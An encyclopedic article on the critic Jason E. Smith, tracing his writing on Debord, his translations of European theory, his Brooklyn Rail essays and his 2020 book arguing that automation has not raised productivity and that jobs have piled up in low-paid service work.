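# Jason E. Smith, critic and writer on automation and capitalism

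## Education, teaching career and early work on art and philosophy

Jason E. Smith is a critic and translator who lives in Los Angeles and teaches in the Graduate Art program at ArtCenter College of Design in Pasadena. He writes on contemporary art, European philosophy and the economics of work. In *Smart Machines and Service Work* (2020), his book on automation, Smith argues that digital technology has done little to raise labor productivity, or output per hour of work. He says the United States is in a long stagnation, with slow growth in output, productivity and business investment, and that jobs have accumulated in low-paid service work such as care, retail and cleaning.

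Jason E. Smith could be confused with Tony Smith, a philosopher at Iowa State University who also writes on technology and capital and who supplied a blurb for Jason E. Smith's book. ArtCenter's *Grad Art Seminar* (2024), the announcement of a public talk, identifies the Jason E. Smith who teaches art there as the book's author. An undated author's note from the publisher Diaphanes, *Jason E. Smith*, credits the same ArtCenter teacher with translations from French that go back to 2002.

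The only public clue to Smith's education is in the earliest of those translations, his and Steven Miller's English version of *Hegel*, a short study by the French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy. The publisher's note describes both translators as doctoral candidates in comparative literature at the University of California, Irvine. There is no public documentation of whether Smith finished the doctorate, or of any earlier degree.

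### ArtCenter

Smith was an assistant professor at ArtCenter by about 2013, according to *Contributors*, the author notes in an issue of *The Nordic Journal of Aesthetics*. He spent the 2013–14 academic year as a fellow of Cornell University's Society for the Humanities, which brings in visiting scholars to work on a common theme. That year's theme was "Occupation", according to *Dean Named Fellow at Cornell* (2013), a Hobart and William Smith Colleges report on the political theorist Jodi Dean's fellowship for the same year. There is no record of what Smith worked on there.

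He was still at Cornell in April 2014, when the college announced in *Contemporary Artist, Curator, Scholar Diana Thater Named Faculty Chair of Graduate Art* (2014) that Thater, who makes video installations, would take over the department in May with Smith as associate chair. The provost, Fred Fehlau, said that together they represented the department's focus on "practice and discourse", by which he meant studio work and theory. Smith represented the theory, the reading and argument that students do alongside making art.

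The program awards a master of fine arts, the usual graduate degree for practicing artists, and takes two years, according to ArtCenter's *Graduate Art program welcomes Laura Owens as Visiting Professor*. The college's *New Chair Diana Thater* (2014) describes a small program, with 35 students, 12 core teachers and 21 adjuncts in the fall of 2014. Each student has a studio, meets faculty there one at a time, and mounts a solo show at the end. Students also attend weekly seminars with visiting artists, historians and philosophers, and they take academic courses, so a philosopher is an ordinary member of the teaching staff.

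Smith later held the chair, but ArtCenter has not published the dates. ArtCenter's *Visual Artist Stan Douglas Named Chair of Graduate Art* (2021) describes the chair as a rotating two-year post and lists Smith and Thater among its recent holders. Thater succeeded a chair who had served for eleven years, and Bruce Hainley held the post during the pandemic and left it in July 2021, so Smith's term must fall between 2014 and 2021.

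He was still teaching in the program in April 2024, when he spoke with the art historian Benjamin Buchloh in its seminar. Smith was then working on a book about art around 1980. In spring 2026 he organized the guest lectures with Jack Bankowsky. ArtCenter's *Grad Art Seminar* (2026) announces one of the evenings, a roundtable on art writing with the *New York Times* critic Jason Farago and Isabelle Graw, who founded the German journal *Texte zur Kunst*.

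In 2014 ArtCenter listed Smith's subjects as contemporary art and aesthetics, modern continental philosophy and political thought since 1968. Ten years later it described them as contemporary politics and political economy. Work and machines already come up in his writing before 2014, so the shift was less abrupt than it appears from these descriptions.

### Debord's films

Smith's largest early project concerned the French writer Guy Debord (1931–1994), whose book *The Society of the Spectacle* (1967) argues that under modern capitalism images have replaced direct relations between people. Debord was also the chief theorist of the Situationist International, an avant-garde group active in art and politics from 1957 to 1972, and made six films, as the Berlin cinema Arsenal notes in *Using Cinema Against Cinema*. Smith edited a special issue of the journal *Grey Room* on the films in 2013.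 According to Diaphanes, Smith was also planning a book about them, though ArtCenter's 2024 note on him does not mention one.

Smith's introduction to the issue, *Guy Debord, Filmmaker*, puts Debord's films at the center of his work, where most readers had treated them as a sideline to the theory. Smith argues that as a writer Debord produced only one work in the full sense, the 1967 book, while his films form a body of work spanning almost three decades. In the scripts, Debord reused and reworked articles first printed in the group's journal, and by the late 1970s he was putting his main theoretical ideas straight into films. Smith attributes the neglect of the films mostly to scarcity, since hardly anyone could see them before an authorized DVD set came out in 2005.

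His best evidence is a comparison of *The Society of the Spectacle* with Debord's 1973 film of it. The voice-over comes entirely from the book, but Debord cut well over half of the text and reordered the rest. The long chapter on the working class, fourth of nine in the book, closes the film, where footage of the revolt of May 1968 alternates with scenes from Eisenstein's *October*. Debord also added an opening on love and a closing tribute to a dead friend, neither of which has a counterpart in the book. These differences, which anyone can check against the text and the DVD, make it hard to call the film an illustration of the book.

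The claim that Debord wrote only one real work is weaker. It relies on classing the later short books, *Comments on the Society of the Spectacle* and *Panegyric*, as essays or interventions, a distinction Smith concedes in a footnote is a working hypothesis. He also acknowledges that although the Situationists called cinema the central art of the age, Debord made only two short films of about twenty minutes each in the group's fifteen years, and no other member made any.

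Smith finds part of his answer in an unsigned article from the first issue of the group's journal, in 1958. According to the article, film depends more than painting does on new technology and heavy investment, so the dominant classes control it tightly. As a result, the most technically advanced art remains the most conservative in form. The Situationists concluded that one should take over the equipment and put it to other uses. Smith points out that this reasoning comes from Marx, who argued that productive powers outgrow the social arrangements that contain them.

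He also returns to the 1973 film for a historical reason. He writes that it came out just as the energies of the late 1960s were running down and capitalism was starting to reorganize itself, a process he thinks shaped the decades up to the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and beyond. The film celebrates the revolt but does not cover the reorganization. Economists usually date the slowdown in US productivity growth from 1973 as well, although Smith does not mention this.

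His own essay in the issue, *Missed Encounters* (2013), discusses one of the short films, *Critique de la séparation* (1961), in which the camera follows a young woman through Paris. The film mixes documentary, detective story and romance, and Smith thinks its broken structure is more than an admission that cinema cannot give shape to life in a society of images. He reads the editing as an effort to make the images meet rather than only replace one another. In his reading, the film lies between the wasted time of everyday life and the short, intense time of the riot, and Debord's point is that a revolution could begin only where the two come together.

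### Translations, and Marx on machines

Smith's translations belong to the same European tradition. Nancy presents Hegel as a thinker of restlessness and anxiety, rather than the textbook philosopher who fits everything into a system. In *Jacques Lacan, Past and Present* (2014), the philosopher Badiou and the historian Roudinesco discuss the French psychoanalyst; Smith translated the book and wrote a foreword on Lacan's late work. Between the two translations, he published a short book in French with Nancy and Philip Armstrong, *Politique et au-delà* (2010), and co-edited the essay collection *Between Hegel and Spinoza* (2012) with Hasana Sharp.

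Two other jobs brought Smith closer to the politics of work. One was writing the preface to *The Soul at Work* (2009) by Franco "Bifo" Berardi, an Italian theorist. Berardi took part in the Autonomist movement of the 1970s, a radical left current outside the parties and unions. He wants to know how workers went from trying to escape work in those years to finding their identity in it.

Smith's preface, *Soul on Strike*, places Berardi in a school of Italian Marxism called workerism (*operaismo*), which holds that workers' resistance comes first and capital reorganizes in response. In the 1960s Italian workers demanded wages without regard to productivity, and whole neighborhoods decided for themselves what they would pay for housing, transport and electricity. The refusal peaked in 1977. Employers then learned to use the desires, talk and feelings that had drawn people away from the factory,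 until people felt most themselves at work. The psychological effects are panic and then depression, as information arrives faster than minds can manage. Smith suggests that this depression is also a kind of slowdown or sabotage, hence his title.

The preface discusses automation through a passage in the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58. Marx imagines a stage at which scientific knowledge, built into machines, does most of the producing. He calls this knowledge the "general intellect". So little human labor would then go into each product that hours of work could no longer measure its value. According to the preface, this stage has already arrived, the labor that society needs has become insignificant, and work survives because it keeps people disciplined and docile. Smith seldom marks where Berardi's argument stops and his own begins, so it is hard to tell how much of this is his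 opinion. The view is nearly the opposite of the one in his 2020 book, in which low-paid, labor-intensive jobs multiply.

Smith also translated Tiqqun's *Introduction to Civil War* (2010) into English with Alexander R. Galloway. Tiqqun was an anonymous French collective named after the journal it published in 1999 and 2001. The collective starts from a claim it attributes to the Greeks, that to hold a position is to take sides and to take sides is to begin a civil war. It argues that the modern state, whether absolute, liberal or welfare, tried to hold off that war through law. The state has since been replaced by what Tiqqun calls Empire, which governs through norms and technical arrangements and uses disorder to stay in control. In Tiqqun's view, society has already ended and cannot be repaired, so people should build a communism out of friendship and shared ways of living, or "forms-of-life".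 Almost all of this argument depends on the opening claim, and a reader who thinks that people can disagree without being at war has little reason to accept the rest.

A translator need not agree with the text, but Smith had used similar language a year earlier, when he called disorder "a technique of government" in the Berardi preface. He later wrote a long article about "form-of-life", a term central to the work of the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben.

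Smith's *Form-of-Life* (2013) draws on a short essay Agamben published in 1993. Agamben holds that in normal times people live many social forms of life, as voters, employees, students or parents. The state can strip these away and leave "naked life", a bare existence wholly exposed to its power. The opposite movement would unite these forms in one form-of-life, a life that nobody could separate from the way it is lived. Agamben thinks thought can do this. He takes from Aristotle the idea that the intellect is a capacity that no single act of thinking uses up. He takes from Dante the idea that no one person or city could ever realize all of this capacity, so it belongs to a multitude.

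This leads Agamben to Marx's passage on machines and a disagreement with the workerists. Marx expected a crisis because capitalism depends on extracting more labor from workers than their wages pay for, which makes no sense once hardly any labor is left to extract. Agamben replies that knowledge already runs production and capitalism continues, so the general intellect can threaten the system only as a shared power to think. Smith finds this unfair to the workerists, who never took the general intellect to mean machinery alone. Paolo Virno, for example, counts the ability to speak, the circulation of feelings and ethical habits as parts of it that no machine can absorb.

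Smith himself proposes that the resistance Agamben has in mind is aesthetic. He points to Agamben's notion of gesture, an action with no goal outside itself, and to Kant's account of beauty, in which a thing looks made for a purpose although nobody can say what the purpose is. He calls this a hypothesis that would need a reading of several more essays to justify, and he recognizes a possible drawback, which is that a way of life beyond politics in this sense may also be beyond conflict. His sympathies seem to lie with the older workerist Mario Tronti, who holds that the working class has power only insofar as it refuses its role within capitalism, and not as a creative force outside it.

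Neither this article nor the Berardi preface contains any figures for jobs, hours or output. The thinkers Smith discusses assume that most production now comes from knowledge and machines, and at this stage he does not dispute it.

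## Essays for the Brooklyn Rail and the path to the book, 2015 to 2020

Smith began writing for the *Brooklyn Rail*, a New York monthly on art, politics and culture, in 2015, and after that his work started to include figures on jobs and output. His essays ran in Field Notes, the magazine's politics and economics section, which Paul Mattick has edited since about the spring of 2014. In columns collected on the magazine's *Paul Mattick* page, Mattick writes that the section aims to "gather information about life in our age of austerity" and to think clearly about it.

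Mattick is a philosopher whose father, also named Paul Mattick, was a well-known council communist. Council communists want workers to run production through their own councils, and they distrust parties, unions and parliaments. Field Notes has no official creed, but much of what it publishes is close to this tradition. Mattick sees little value in elections, and he thinks Keynesian remedies, in which governments borrow and spend to restart growth, fail to deal with the actual state of capitalism.

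### Riots, elections and full employment

Smith's first essay for the section, *Since the End of the Movement of the Squares* (2015), reviews *To Our Friends* by the Invisible Committee, an anonymous French group that many readers regard as the successor to Tiqqun. Mattick, in an editor's note also titled *To Our Friends* (2015), introduced it and a second review as friendly responses, and Smith's tone is friendly, though his criticisms are fairly severe.

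The Committee holds that the uprisings after 2008 were insurrections that failed to become revolutions because they lacked strategy and organization. Smith doubts that they were insurrections at all. He finds the Occupy movement in the United States mostly toothless, and thinks the crowds in the squares of Spain and Greece put their energy into assemblies. Even in Egypt there was no large movement to occupy factories, and the army never split. He also points out that the Committee ends up calling for a party, as the old left did, despite its contempt for the old left.

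The book's central chapter argues that power now lies in infrastructure and supply chains, so the blockade should replace the strike, and anyone can join a blockade. Smith replies that these same supply chains helped break the power of workers in Europe and the United States by moving factories overseas. People may block ports and roads because they have no factory left to strike in. If trade depends on a few ports, the dockworkers there also have far more power than others who might join a blockade.

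The Committee's example is France in 2010, when protesters against a pension reform blockaded fuel refineries. A trade union controlled the blockade and could end it by reopening the valves. The Committee concludes that rebels should seek out workers with technical mastery of such plants. Smith responds with the passage on machines from Marx's *Grundrisse*, in which the worker becomes a watchman, and argues that someone who watches an automated refinery for warning lights has not mastered it. This is only half convincing, since the union's members evidently knew how to shut the plants and restart them. Smith also puts manufacturing at less than 5 percent of US employment. The share was nearly 9 percent, which is still small enough to support his point that most workers in rich countries have little direct control over production.

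His next essay is about Syriza, a coalition of Greek left groups under Alexis Tsipras that won the election of January 2015 on a promise to end the spending cuts that Greece's lenders demanded. It accepted new cuts in July, days after voters had rejected them in a referendum, and Tsipras won again in September. Field Notes had published skeptical essays about Syriza from early on. Pavlos Roufos wrote in *If Syriza is the answer, then the question was wrong* (2015) that the left was wrong to see the party as a last chance against austerity and that the right was wrong to see it as a radical threat. Cognord wrote *The Syriza trilogy* (2015) as someone who had taken part in the Greek protests and watched them collapse.

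Smith argues in *All Tomorrow's Parties* (2015) that Syriza rose because the protests of 2008 to 2012 had died down, and that it could not revive them from office. The party's left wing had hoped a government and a street movement would strengthen each other, but no such movement emerged, and the government called another vote instead. Following Badiou, Smith describes elections as the state's standard weapon against revolt, because people who stayed at home can outvote the much smaller number who occupied a square. On this view, a movement might do better to prevent an election than to win one. He also cites the record of large left parties such as the French Communists, who helped end the general strike of 1968.

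Some of his evidence has little to do with elections. Greece used the euro and so could not devalue its currency, and polls showed strong support in the police and army for the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn. Any Greek government would have faced these limits, including one that came to power through an uprising. Smith also admits that movements fall apart through their own divisions, and that one strong enough to halt the economy would have to feed and house people while it was halted, but he proposes no organization that could do so.

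In *Let Us Be Terrible* (2016), Smith writes about *Jacobin*, a New York socialist magazine that had backed Bernie Sanders for the Democratic presidential nomination. After Sanders lost heavily on March 15, 2016, Peter Frase, an editor of the magazine, argued that the campaign was really a social movement. Smith thinks Frase was trying to make a defeat look better than it was. He traces *Jacobin* to the Democratic Socialists of America, which had spent decades trying to move the Democratic Party to the left, and sees the magazine as repackaging that strategy for younger readers.

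Smith is most interested in the magazine's demand for full employment. He writes that protesters since 2008 had called for democracy, access to goods and an end to policing, but nowhere for more work. He also argues that capitalism could not supply more work after four decades of weak growth and profits. He dismisses the economist J. W. Mason's projection of 5 percent annual growth under a Sanders presidency as fantasy. The projection was never tested, but Smith was wrong that full employment would take an extraordinary boom. US unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in late 2019 with annual growth of roughly 2 to 3 percent.

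Smith then describes what he calls "a more plausible scenario", in which a new wave of automation destroys jobs on a huge scale. He cites a 2013 report from Oxford's Martin School, in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that almost half of US jobs were at risk from computers. In Smith's scenario, low-paid workers are safe for a while because replacing them saves little. Competition then pushes firms to automate professional work too, and people without wages cannot buy what the machines produce. A year later he argued nearly the opposite without mentioning the change.

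### *Nowhere to Go*

*Nowhere to Go* (2017) appeared in two parts, in the March and April issues. The title comes from James Boggs, a Black autoworker who spent more than twenty years at a Chrysler plant in Detroit and published *The American Revolution: Pages from a Negro Worker's Notebook* in 1963.

Boggs begins with the sit-down strikes of the 1930s, when workers occupied tire and car plants. Their union, the United Auto Workers, had banned the tactic by 1939, and it promised not to strike during the Second World War. Workers struck anyway, and Boggs counts 8,708 strikes involving more than four million people in two years of the war. Unofficial strikes went on into the mid-1950s, and workers used them to control the pace of production. Then Chrysler, with the union's approval, quickly brought in automatic machinery. Workers could no longer slow the line so easily, and many could expect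 to lose their jobs. Boggs wrote that nobody had seriously wanted to strike since.

The word "automation" was still fairly new. *The Automation Myth* (RealClearBooks, 2022) traces it to a department that Ford set up in 1947, which relied mostly on nineteenth-century methods of speeding up the line. Boggs used the word to mean a system of machines that set the pace themselves, and he expected automation to end in "full unemployment".

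He believed this wave differed from earlier ones because "the displaced men have nowhere to go". Farmers who lost their work to machines in the 1920s could move to the cities and take factory jobs, as he says in a passage that Bunk reprints. Autoworkers could not go back to the farms because machines had taken those jobs too, and Black workers who had left the South did not want to return to segregation. Boggs thought Black workers would lose their jobs first and everyone else would follow.

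This failed as a forecast. Smith writes that within a few years the growing service sector was absorbing most of the people Boggs had expected to be left out. He finds that fears of automation return about every thirty years. John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment" in 1930, and writers of the 1950s and 1960s worried about "cybernation". Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) predicted an almost fully automated service sector by the middle of the twenty-first century. The latest round came after the crisis of 2008, with books such as Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*. But past false alarms cannot prove that the next machines will be like the last ones, and Smith's stronger evidence is about productivity.

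If machines were replacing workers quickly, output per hour of work should rise quickly too. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Smith thinks little had changed since. He cites Robert Gordon's finding that US productivity grew more slowly between 2004 and 2014 than in any other decade. Smith adds that investment in software and computers had fallen by a quarter since 1999. He doesn't say how this was measured, but it can only be true of investment as a share of the economy, because dollar spending rose.

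Productivity jumped in 2008–09 only because firms cut hours faster than output fell. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the manufacturing industries that used the most information technology. Where productivity rose in those industries after the late 1990s, they were producing relatively less with far fewer workers. Smith needs this finding because a rise in output per hour might otherwise be attributed to robots.

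He blames the stagnation on low profits. Profit rates began to fall in the mid-1960s, so firms had less money to invest in new machinery. One common explanation is that strong unions and full employment had pushed wages too high. Smith objects that wages then stagnated for forty years without restoring profits to their old level. He mentions two other explanations, too much manufacturing capacity worldwide and a growing share of unproductive labor, but does not choose between them here.

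Part One also criticizes the left-wing case for a world without work. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams call for full automation and a basic income. They want to raise wages because they accept that low wages discourage firms from buying machines. Smith points out that, by their own reasoning, the workers who won a raise would then lose their jobs. He traces hopes like theirs to Antonio Negri's optimistic reading of Marx on machines. Smith had presented a similar view in the 2009 Berardi preface without disputing it.

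The second part of *Nowhere to Go* (2017) starts with the oil industry, which lost about 30 percent of its jobs in the price collapse of 2014. The *New York Times* had reported that Texas oil companies were replacing workers with machines after the collapse. Smith answers that employment had risen by as much as 150 percent in the boom that came before. Machines reduce the number of jobs only if they replace workers faster than output grows, and during a boom output can grow faster.

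He adds that the oil industry is too small and unusual to be a good guide to other industries. Oil and gas extraction employed 178,000 people out of a US workforce of 152 million, which is about 0.12 percent, not the .001 percent Smith gives. His comparison still holds, since shops, restaurants and hotels employed some 30 million people, about 170 times as many.

Smith cites *Financial Times* writer Matthew Klein's figure that 94 percent of new US jobs since 2000 were in education, health care, social assistance, bars, restaurants and retail. Of the fifteen occupations that the government projected would add the most jobs by 2024, eleven required less than a bachelor's degree. Median pay in those eleven ranged from $18,000 to $31,000 a year.

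Smith notes that statisticians count almost anything outside farming and industry as "services." When a manufacturer replaces its own cleaners and accountants with outside firms, the same work is reclassified from manufacturing to services, so some of the growth in services is only a change of label. Dishwashers and cars replaced servants and coachmen but also created new services, as people found work selling, repairing, insuring and financing the machines.

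The remaining work is hard to speed up. The economist William Baumol called such work "technologically stagnant". A teacher can take more pupils, and a nurse more patients, but beyond some point the teaching or care gets worse. On these grounds Smith now rejects the Oxford estimate of 47 percent that he had used a year before. He prefers a 2016 OECD paper in which Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn examined the separate tasks within each job and found only 9 percent of jobs at high risk. He also cites James Bessen's work on bank tellers, whose numbers rose slightly after cash machines arrived, as they spent more time dealing with customers.

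The essay then turns to Marx's theory of profit, in which only labor produces surplus value, and the profit rate is that surplus value divided by everything the capitalist has spent on machines, materials and wages. If a firm spends $50 on machines and materials and $50 on wages, and gets $50 of surplus value, its profit rate is 50 percent. If it then mechanizes, spending $90 on machines and materials and $10 on wages, each dollar of wages might bring in $3 of surplus value instead of $1. But the total would be only $30, so the profit rate would fall to 30 percent. Marx expected firms to mechanize one kind of work after another until profits were too low to justify new machines.

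Smith thinks Marx was right about profits and wrong about the kind of work most people would do. Capitalists have turned care and housework into paid jobs without finding a way to mechanize them. Since wages are the main cost in these jobs, any raise comes out of profits or pushes up prices, which helps keep pay low.

A difficulty for Smith's argument is that, by Marx's reasoning, an economy full of labor-intensive work should produce plenty of surplus value. Smith comes close to answering this only in a footnote, where he says that much service work helps to sell goods and produces no surplus value. That would cover shop assistants, but not the home health aides whom a company hires out for profit.

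Smith concludes that piecemeal automation is unlikely to free large numbers of people from work or make them unemployed. If artificial intelligence does make headway, he expects it to displace workers in accounting, finance and data first, and to push them into low-paid personal services. He returns to Paul Mason's idea of "affection work", in which people sell the company and kindness they now give for free. Smith had presented this in the *Jacobin* essay as the only way out of mass unemployment, but he now uses it to explain why mass unemployment may never come.

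Smith is gloomy about organizing these workers, because a few people can stop a car plant but shops and restaurants are small and scattered. The essay ends with Boggs, who wrote that the means to live without working were already "all around them" and that the only question was how to take them. Smith says this is just as true now. This ending is strange after two long articles on how hard most work is to automate, unless he means that people could share out existing wealth, which he does not explain.

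The essay found readers outside the radical left. A post on the economics blog EconoSpeak, *Why Economists Are Bad At Economics* (2017), recommended it and advised anyone who wanted to understand robots and wages to "ask an art school professor". The art site e-flux reprinted an excerpt as *Automation, then and now*.

### From Graeber to the book

The anthropologist David Graeber, a prominent figure in Occupy, argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that a large share of modern jobs seem pointless even to the people who do them. In his review, *Jobs, Bullshit, and the Bureaucratization of the World* (2018), Smith agrees that many people find their work pointless but rejects Graeber's explanation.

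Graeber relies on workers' own sense of whether their jobs are useful, and tends to count making, moving and repairing things as real work. Smith asks whether a trucker who delivers soft drinks does more good than a receptionist who helps patients with insurance forms. He thinks that usefulness is a political question and that Marx's distinction between productive and unproductive labor explains more, because it depends on how a job relates to profit.

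He also disputes Graeber's numbers. Graeber claims that waiters, barbers and shop assistants have remained a steady fifth or so of the workforce, and that most new service jobs are in administration, finance and information. Smith replies that finance provides barely 5 percent of US jobs, while retail, leisure and hospitality provide 20 percent and health care 13 percent. *The Plague of Pointless Work*, in The Nation, also used Smith's government figures against Graeber. The figures refute the claim about finance but are weaker against the claim about administration, since hospitals and shops also employ clerks and managers, and Smith himself says that unproductive work exists in every sector.

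Graeber attributes useless staff to their bosses' love of hierarchy, and suggests the system may no longer be capitalism. Smith thinks ordinary profit-seeking is enough to explain these jobs. When returns in manufacturing fell, investors moved their money into finance. He expects many pointless jobs to disappear once production no longer serves profit, but by then, he writes, "we will have abolished wage-labor altogether".

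Smith's next essay, *Life Comes At You Fast*, ran in the Brooklyn Rail's April 2020 issue, early in the pandemic. It opens with the Federal Reserve's surprise half-point interest rate cut on March 3, to 1.25 percent, two weeks before a scheduled meeting. It was the Fed's first emergency cut since October 2008, and investors, Smith writes, were "far from reassured". He had already argued in 2017 that years of cheap credit had gone into real estate and finance instead of new production.

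By then the book was nearly finished. It originated in the notes to *Nowhere to Go*, where Smith says he hopes to deal with productive and unproductive labor in "a short book on the subject". In the same notes, he thanks Mattick for criticizing drafts of both parts and calls his contribution "a long footnote" to *Misery and Debt*, a 2010 essay in the journal *Endnotes* on surplus workers and the service economy.

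Mattick also edits a series of short books, which Reaktion Books publishes with the *Rail* and describes in *Field Notes* as analyses of "today's global turmoil as it unfolds". Phil Neel's *Hinterland* opened the series in 2018, and *Smart Machines and Service Work* became its fourth title in 2020.

The book keeps Smith's main argument from 2017, about weak productivity, low investment and services that are hard to automate. Judging by a program on WFHB, a community radio station in Indiana, his additions include cross-subsidy, in which a company uses a profitable business to support a weak one, as Amazon does with its web services and its online store. Another is the "zombie firm", which earns almost nothing and survives on cheap credit.

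The book also draws on newer strikes and protests, including the French Gilets Jaunes and the 2018 West Virginia teachers' strike. In *Nowhere to Go*, Smith had borrowed the sociologist Beverly Silver's point that teachers, although each works alone in a classroom, can disrupt a whole area by striking, because parents must then find other childcare.

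## The argument of Smart Machines and Service Work, and its critics

Reaktion Books published *Smart Machines and Service Work* on November 16, 2020. The 160-page book has seven chapters, which run from a history of automation to Marx's account of surplus workers. Grevis published a French edition, *Les capitalistes rêvent-ils de moutons électriques ?* ("Do capitalists dream of electric sheep?"), according to *Le capitalisme stagnant et l'illusion de la rupture technologique*, Contretemps' French translation of an interview with Smith. Reaktion lists the Spanish rights as sold. *El capitalismo estancado y la ilusión de la ruptura tecnológica* (2022) is a Spanish translation of the same interview.

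The *Brooklyn Rail* published the English original of the interview, *The Upstarts and the Mandarins* (2020), in the same month the book came out. The interviewer, Iowa State philosopher Tony Smith, asks friendly questions, but the interview is still the best short guide to the argument because Jason E. Smith explains nearly every step in his own words.

### The missing surge in productivity

Smith rejects both the optimists' prediction that automation will bring growth and leisure and the pessimists' prediction that it will bring mass unemployment, because both assume that machines are about to raise labor productivity very quickly. He argues that mass unemployment comes from economic collapse rather than from new technology. After the Second World War, in the wave he calls Automation 1.0, American industry mechanized rapidly and the workers it shed mostly found other jobs. But he concedes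 that another such wave would probably raise unemployment in the long run, so he disagrees with the pessimists mainly about whether one is coming.

Smith defines automation fairly strictly. Non.copyriot's *Automation. On Jason E. Smith's “Smart Machines and Service Work”*, an unsigned review, traces his definition to the economist Friedrich Pollock, for whom automation meant machines controlling other machines. Oil refineries and chemical plants came close to this early on because their products flow. Smith finds that the fully automated factory remains mostly a vision. He calls the typical inventions since 2000 "toys, not tools". He regards the smartphone as a combination of older devices and Uber as a taxi service that found a way around labor law.

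Smith's main evidence is still Solow's remark about computers and the productivity statistics, which describes what economists call the productivity paradox. Smith points out that the slowdown began around 1970, just as Intel was bringing out the first microprocessor. Citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, he says US productivity grew 1.3 percent a year from 1973 to 1990. The bureau's standard series, which covers private business outside farming, shows 1.3 or 1.4 percent. From 1947 to 1973 the rate was about 2.8 percent. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the older rate and in 54 years at 1.3 percent. His figure for the 2010s, under 1 percent, is also roughly right, as the official rate was close to 1 percent.

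Smith says productivity "nudged modestly upward" in the 1990s, but from about 1995 to 2005 it grew nearly as fast as it had after the war, and many economists attributed much of the improvement to computers. Solow himself said in 2000 that computers had begun to show up in the statistics. This decade is hard for Smith to explain, because he attributes slow productivity growth to a burden that builds up over time and so should not lift for ten years.

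Non.copyriot's reviewer also attributes two doubtful figures to the book. The first is a rise in US service workers from 62 million in 1953 to 140 million in 2010, which matches total employment, not service employment. The second is productivity growth of minus 0.2 percent for 2007 to 2017, which is well below the official rate for the whole economy. Either Smith or the reviewer may have made the mistake.

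The other half of Smith's case is low investment, since firms that were automating would be buying machines. According to the same review, he uses Robert Gordon's figures, in which net investment averaged 3.2 percent of the capital stock between 1970 and 2002 but was only 1 percent in 2013. Horgan (2021), in *Android paranoia*, highlights Smith's finding that American corporations instead spent $3 of every $5 of net profit on buying back their own shares between 2015 and 2017.

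Smith goes too far when he tells Tony Smith that the big technology companies invest relatively little in research. Alphabet spent about $21 billion on research and development in 2018, or 16 percent of its revenue, and Facebook spent about 18 percent. He could still make the separate argument that the research did little for productivity elsewhere.

### Baumol's explanation and Smith's objection

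Baumol, whose idea of stagnant work Smith had used in 2017, offered an explanation of how machines can improve quickly while the economy grows slowly. Some industries keep making more with fewer workers. Their products get cheaper, so people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on services such as teaching, care and restaurant meals. These services take about as many hours of work as they ever did, so the workers those industries no longer need move into them.

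Suppose that half of all workers are in a sector where productivity grows 4 percent a year, and half are in one where it does not grow at all. If an hour's work is worth the same in both, productivity in the whole economy grows 2 percent a year. If workers then move until four fifths of them are in the sector without growth, the economy's rate falls to 0.8 percent, even though productivity in the other sector still grows 4 percent a year. If the movement continues, growth approaches zero, which gives Smith the title of his fourth chapter.

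Smith accepts that something like this has happened but thinks Baumol describes it badly. "Services" covers bankers, schoolteachers and dishwashers, whose work has little in common, and he doubts that anyone can compare their productivity. One of his examples, in Non.copyriot's summary, is a firm that raises its output from 50,000 units to 100,000 while cutting its price from €100 to €50. Its physical productivity doubles, but its revenue stays at €5 million.

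Statisticians correct for falling prices, so this case is less damaging than it looks. Finance is harder because nobody can say what a unit of banking is. Smith's other hard case, the public school, does not affect the 1.3 percent figure because the bureau's series leaves out government. The Brooklyn Rail's *The Future of Automation* (2021), a joint review of Smith's book and a similar one by Aaron Benanav, calls even the best productivity indexes informed guesses and notes that Smith has to use them like everyone else. But if the numbers are too confused to support Baumol, they are also weak evidence for the stagnation Smith describes.

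### Productive and unproductive labor

Smith's alternative is the distinction between productive and unproductive labor, which he had used against Graeber. For Marx, profit comes from surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond what their wages cost. Productive labor is wage labor that produces surplus value for a private employer. Other labor is unproductive, even if it is useful. Non.copyriot's reviewer quotes Marx's example of a clown and a tailor. The clown works for a circus owner and brings in more than he is paid, so his labor is productive. The tailor comes to the capitalist's house to mend his trousers and is paid out of the capitalist's income, so his labor is unproductive.

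Much of the work in a modern economy is also unproductive because it helps firms sell goods, move money or control staff, which in Marx's theory creates no new value. Cashiers, advertisers, bankers and supervisors all do this kind of work. An advertising agency may be profitable, but its profit is a share of surplus value that workers produced elsewhere. Smith applies the same reasoning to the state, following the elder Paul Mattick's *Marx and Keynes* (1969). A government that pays teachers or buys weapons is spending surplus value from the private economy, even if it borrows the money first.

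A second example shows how this affects profit. Suppose productive workers create surplus value of 100 on a total capital of 500. If unproductive costs take 20, then 80 is left and the profit rate is 16 percent. If those costs rise to 50, only 50 is left and the rate drops to 10 percent, although the productive workers create as much as before. To get back to 16 percent, employers would have to raise surplus value to 130.

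Smith takes the historical version of this argument from the economist Fred Moseley, who also wrote a blurb for the book. In Moseley's account, US wages stagnated and productivity rose moderately after the 1970s, which should have restored profits, but a growing proportion of unproductive labor used up the gain. Smith adds that the growth of unproductive labor needs explaining, since firms could in principle mechanize sales as fast as production.

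Smith's explanation is that production concentrates while selling stays scattered. In his example, as Horgan describes it, China makes 80 percent of the world's air conditioners, and one company, Gree, makes a third of all those for homes. The units are then sold through many small shops, each of which needs staff. Cars are similar, since a highly automated factory still depends on salespeople who deal with one customer at a time.

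When profits are low, firms that can't expand total surplus value compete harder for shares of it, and they hire more advertisers, accountants and supervisors to do so. These workers add to costs, so profits fall further and leave even less money for new machines. Smith calls such work "zero-sum" activity, a phrase he borrows from the British financial regulator Adair Turner.

This part of the book has confused even sympathetic readers. The *Morning Star*, a British socialist newspaper, takes Smith to mean that all service workers are unproductive. The Brooklyn Rail's reviewer applies the term to small businesses that cover their costs but never expand. But Smith says that many service jobs do produce value. That leaves him with the difficulty from his 2017 essay, since home health aides employed by a private company are as productive as Marx's clown. Care work is among the fastest-growing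 kinds of employment, so growth in low-paid services does not by itself show growth in unproductive labor. To show that, Smith would need a count of unproductive jobs, which official statistics do not provide because a single firm often has both productive and unproductive jobs.

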